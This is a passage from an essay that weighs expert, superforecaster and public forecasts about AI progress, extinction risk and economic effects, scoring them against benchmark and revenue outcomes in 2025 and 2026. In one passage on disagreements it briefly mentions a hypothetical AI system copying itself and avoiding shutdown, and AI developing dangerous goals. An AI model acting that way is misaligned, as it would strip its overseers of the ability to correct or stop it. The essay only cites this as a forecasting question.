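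He also warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two figures, since both groups could be wrong in the same direction. The institute's survey of the public gives a reason to worry about this. Several hundred people recruited online gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100, which is between the two groups' figures. When the researchers showed the same people the probabilities of some rare events and asked again, the median fell to one in 30 million. In a follow-up with different examples, several people chose the lowest number offered, so the new answers may be no better than the old ones. Nobody has repeated the test with the superforecasters or the experts. They are more used to probabilities, so their answers would probably change less, but nobody has shown that their forecasts are precise enough to justify the second decimal place in 0.38%.

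### The first scored results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. They concerned AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate participant groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile.

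The tournament compared people chosen for forecasting skill with people chosen for knowledge, whereas Tetlock's specialists and dilettantes differed mainly in knowledge. If skill and knowledge both improve forecasts, the two groups' advantages could cancel out and produce equal scores. So although the near tie looks like Tetlock's result, it doesn't show that knowledge of a subject adds nothing. An expert with a superforecaster's skill might beat both groups.

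Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The questions favoured such rules, since many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, over five times the largest gap between groups, so for questions like these, combining forecasts would help far more than choosing the right kind of forecaster. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

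The experts did better than the superforecasters on the AI questions. Three of the questions asked for the best AI score on a standard test: MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects; and QuALITY, questions about long passages of text. A fourth asked when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

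| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' probability ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The last column of the table gives the ratio by which each outcome favours the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters'. If the four questions were independent, multiplying the ratios would give about 65, and someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to have the better view of AI progress would now be more than 98% sure that the experts had it.

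But the questions aren't independent. All four depend on how quickly language models improved between 2022 and 2025, and two are about competition mathematics. Anyone who expected fast progress in 2022 would have given higher probabilities on all four, and the surprisingly high MATH score made the Olympiad result less surprising. If the four results count as one piece of evidence, they favour the experts by only about 3 to 1. The right ratio is probably higher, since reading long passages and solving Olympiad problems are different skills, but it is far below 65 to 1.

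These figures may also come from only a few experts. Participants had to answer only a random selection of the shorter-range questions. So few AI specialists estimated the cost of training the largest AI models that *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* pooled their answers with those of the other experts. The pooled estimate was $60 million, compared with $35 million for the superforecasters. Karger expected both estimates to be too low, especially the superforecasters'.

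The climate results are another reason for caution. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Four related questions aren't enough to tell whether their better AI forecasts reflect real knowledge of AI or a general tendency to expect rapid change that happened to be right this time.

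### From test scores to extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their beliefs about the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Accuracy on these questions is therefore no reason to prefer the 0.38% estimate to the 3% estimate, or the reverse. The results also weaken the claim that good forecasting leads people to worry less about AI, since the best short-range forecasters in the tournament were about as worried as the worst.

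However, the test was weak, because accuracy can show which of two groups forecasts better only if their forecasts differ, and on the short-range questions, such as those for 2024, they mostly didn't. Karger compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried and found that their median forecasts on these questions were much alike.

Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they won't soon be proved wrong. That would explain why the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. These participants also overestimated how worried others were about the long run. A more charitable explanation is that the camps disagree about things that short-range questions don't cover, such as whether a much more capable AI would develop dangerous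 goals and how well society would respond. The 2023 collaboration gives this some support. The Forecasting Research Institute had its participants search for questions, mostly due by 2030, whose answers would bring the two groups closer together. Participants expected one of the best questions, whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown, to close only about 5% of the gap.

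The tournament's next large set of questions comes due in 2030, and experts and superforecasters differ more on some of them. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across most kinds of mental work) exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if it happens, but the superforecasters by only 99 to 91 if it doesn't, because both groups thought it unlikely.

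## AI researcher surveys and forecasting panels tested by events in 2025 and 2026

The tournament's next large batch of questions won't be resolved for years, but other forecasts about AI can already be checked. Some come from surveys, in which thousands of researchers each answer once and nobody scores them individually. Others come from a panel whose members answer new questions every month, so that its organisers can compare the answers with events.

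### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023 Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method explains that the invitation gave the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to answer. Respondents received about $50 for taking part but had nothing to gain from being accurate. AI Impacts chose them for publishing AI research, which is no evidence of forecasting skill.

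*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the 2023 respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047. A year earlier the date had been 2060. Other respondents, chosen at random, were asked when every occupation would become fully automatable, and their date was 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better than people should be able to do every job too, and the second date should be no later than the first. The wording alone seems to have moved the answer by 69 years, and averaging can't remove an error that all respondents share.

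The answers about risk were steadier. AI Impacts asked about human extinction or similarly severe outcomes in four ways, and the median answer was 5% for three versions and 10% for the other. Depending on the version, 38% to 51% of respondents gave these outcomes at least a 10% chance.

Researchers who said they had given little or no thought to the social effects of very advanced AI also had a median of 5%, so the result doesn't depend on a committed minority. This is some evidence against the suspicion that AI experts worry because worried people join the field, but people who have hardly considered a question may pick 5% because it sounds small. AI Impacts itself advises treating the survey's forecasts as rough estimates.

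Grace's team ran the next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The team asked researchers when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In September 2026, AI seems to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Formal validation could take several years, Todd notes, but by October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

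A median of 2054 leaves half the probability for earlier dates. A respondent who spread that half evenly over the thirty years to 2054 would have given a solution by the end of 2026 a chance of only about 3%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about AI's potential. On this question, the respondents were much too pessimistic despite any such bias.

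### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years. The panel began with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, according to the institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The institute also puts the questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Panellists explain their reasoning in writing, and most questions have answers that the institute can later check.

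More than half of LEAP's experts are economists or policy specialists, who may know no more about training a language model than a well-read superforecaster does. This made little difference to the forecasts in the first three rounds of questions. The institute compared every pair of expert groups on each question about AI progress, and only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, about as many as chance would produce. Because similar forecasts get similar scores, the computer scientists' median forecasts on these questions could not be much more accurate than the economists'. The large disagreements were within professions. A quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less.

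The first report wrongly stated that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose that scenario in December 2030 as the closest match to reality.

The two questions can have quite different answers. Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share of the panel is then 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 26%, although the panellist gives rapid progress only a 10% chance. Readers noticed the problem in November 2025, and the institute corrected the description in its report within days. This did not fix the data, since some panellists had probably misread the question as well, and one superforecaster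 admitted doing so.

The institute chose this odd design so that the forecast can be scored by counting votes, even if people still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid.

### How experts and superforecasters compared

In the 2025 rounds, superforecasters' forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from experts' in 69% of cases. Superforecasters predicted less AI progress than experts in 26% of cases and more in 4%. For example, the median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of American rideshare trips by the end of 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. But superforecasters expected more from AI-discovered drugs, predicting that they would make up 45% of sales from newly approved drugs in 2040, compared with the experts' 25%.

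By spring 2026 the gap had narrowed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a round that ran from 20 April to 11 May and repeated a question from the previous summer about AI's impact on society by 2040. Panellists spread their probability over a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them.

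This kind of movement fits the Good Judgment Project's finding that accurate forecasters revise often. It also suggests that the superforecasters started further from their current estimates. Neither group has been proved right about 2040, and both could be moving in the wrong direction.

The same round asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the wording needs care. Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree that AGI exists. Then they gave the year in which they expected this, assuming it happens at all. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

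- It can outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of 80% that AGI will arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the median arrival year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The dates by which the groups think AGI is more likely than not to have arrived are later, because those medians leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive before 2100. For a typical expert, the chance is about 40% by 2050 (half of 80%) and roughly 60% by 2065, so it passes 50% between those years.

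The three-year gap between the superforecasters and the experts is small compared with this uncertainty, since the experts' middle estimates alone run from 2039 to 2065. There may also have been some confusion about the question, because a footnote in the institute's post defines AGI differently, as AI that beats the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The superforecasters' 2047 matches the date in the 2023 researcher survey only by coincidence, because that survey asked about all tasks, including physical ones.

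In the next round, which closed on 10 June 2026, superforecasters thought it more likely than experts did that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports median probabilities of 70% for superforecasters, 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk in the 2022 tournament therefore don't reflect a general belief that AI is harmless.

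The institute published only the experts' medians for a much larger catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. These were 2% by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The experts thought the speed of progress could change the risk fivefold, so anyone who uses their estimates also needs a view on how fast AI will improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that in the following round, on AI's benefits, experts expected equally large effects from rapid progress, including a ten-year rise in life expectancy.

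### Forecasts that met outcomes

The clearest results so far concern test scores and revenue. FrontierMath tests models on very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) tests them on difficult programming problems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "80% time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for software tasks that the model completes 80% of the time.

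| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 23% of LEAP experts expected AI to have all but solved it by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | Median expert: 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| METR 80% time horizon | End of 2026: experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
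| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The programming result is weaker evidence than it looks because the hard set contained only 15 problems at the time, as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* pointed out. The leading models had each solved one when the institute asked its question. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 later solved five, enough to reach the experts' forecast for 2030. Todd gives a higher score of 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight problems. By either score, the experts underestimated the pace of progress, but with so few problems, one lucky solution adds almost seven percentage points.

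The superforecasters expected faster progress on METR's measure than the experts did. Asked when a model would manage eight-hour tasks 80% of the time, the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030. By May, when METR added Anthropic's Mythos model, the best result had doubled since the survey opened. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes less than one and a half doublings, so unless progress slows sharply, the superforecasters' date will be closer than the experts'.

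### Todd's ranking

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and a LEAP panellist, compared the groups in October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it by less. In his view, the leaders of AI companies had overestimated it slightly, since events they predicted would happen in six months tended to happen in six to eighteen.

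Todd also scored his own forecasts. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most panellists predicted, and gave it a 7% chance of solving a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027. His explanation is partly that AI began improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last. He often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Guessing that an unusual spurt will fade is normally good practice, and superforecasters are especially good at it, but here it made forecasts worse.

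He also misjudged how test scores rise. A model that goes from 2% to 4% has doubled its score, and an equally large step from 10% may take it to 20% rather than 12%. Someone who works with these tests every day is more likely to know that, so this is one place where knowledge of AI should improve a forecast.

The claim that most people underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve is hard to dispute. It agrees with the 2022 tournament, where both experts and superforecasters guessed too low on the AI questions, though experts came closer. How the groups rank in accuracy is less certain. Experts and superforecasters mostly made indistinguishable forecasts in 2025, superforecasters expected faster progress on METR's longer tasks, and Todd quotes only the superforecasters' forecast for revenue. The results also aren't independent of one another, as was true of the tournament's AI questions.

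Scoring forecasts before their deadline also favours Todd's conclusion. A forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low as soon as AI passes the predicted figure, but nobody can show that it was too high until the year is over. Anyone who scores such forecasts in October will therefore find more that were too low than too high. This can't explain the FrontierMath result, where AI reached in 2026 a level that most experts did not expect before 2031, but it could affect results closer to the forecasts. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

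Company leaders are even harder to rank. They made public statements, usually without probabilities, while panellists answered fixed questions. Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, but it did not do so across the board. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, and most of that period is still to come. A rule that allows events to take up to three times as long as promised also gives the leaders a lot of leeway. Their forecasts may well have been a useful guide to the direction of technical progress, but nobody has tested them the way panellists are tested.

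*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over much of AI research within a few years, is a bold forecast with more specific predictions. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, much less than the roughly $65 billion Anthropic was earning. Overall, though, the scenario was somewhat too fast. Its writers later estimated that events had moved at 70–90% of its speed.

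Cautious forecasts did better on the wider economy. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd, who expected the same, agrees that there hasn't been one. LEAP's median expert predicted that the number of white-collar jobs in the United States would still grow by 2% by 2030, compared with the 6.8% implied by past trends. That forecast can't be judged yet. So far, people have underestimated what AI systems could do and what companies would pay for them, but they have been right to expect slow change in the economy as a whole. Knowing how quickly models improve helps in forecasting capabilities and spending, but the wider economic effects also depend on how firms reorganise work, which AI researchers have no special record of predicting.

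AI systems now forecast general questions about politics and economics about as well as many skilled people. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), the leading models had better Brier scores than the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, but worse scores than forecasters with strong records. *AI forecasting in 2026* also ranks professionals above individual AI systems, and warns that claims of parity often rest on old questions whose answers may have leaked into the test. For someone deciding whom to trust about AI, an AI system is best treated as one more generalist. It can cheaply supply base rates to an AI researcher who lacks forecasting experience, which reduces the advantage of asking a superforecaster instead. But its record, like the superforecasters', comes from questions that resolve within months, and it was trained on much of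 the same writing about AI that human forecasters read, so its agreement with them is only weak evidence that they are right.
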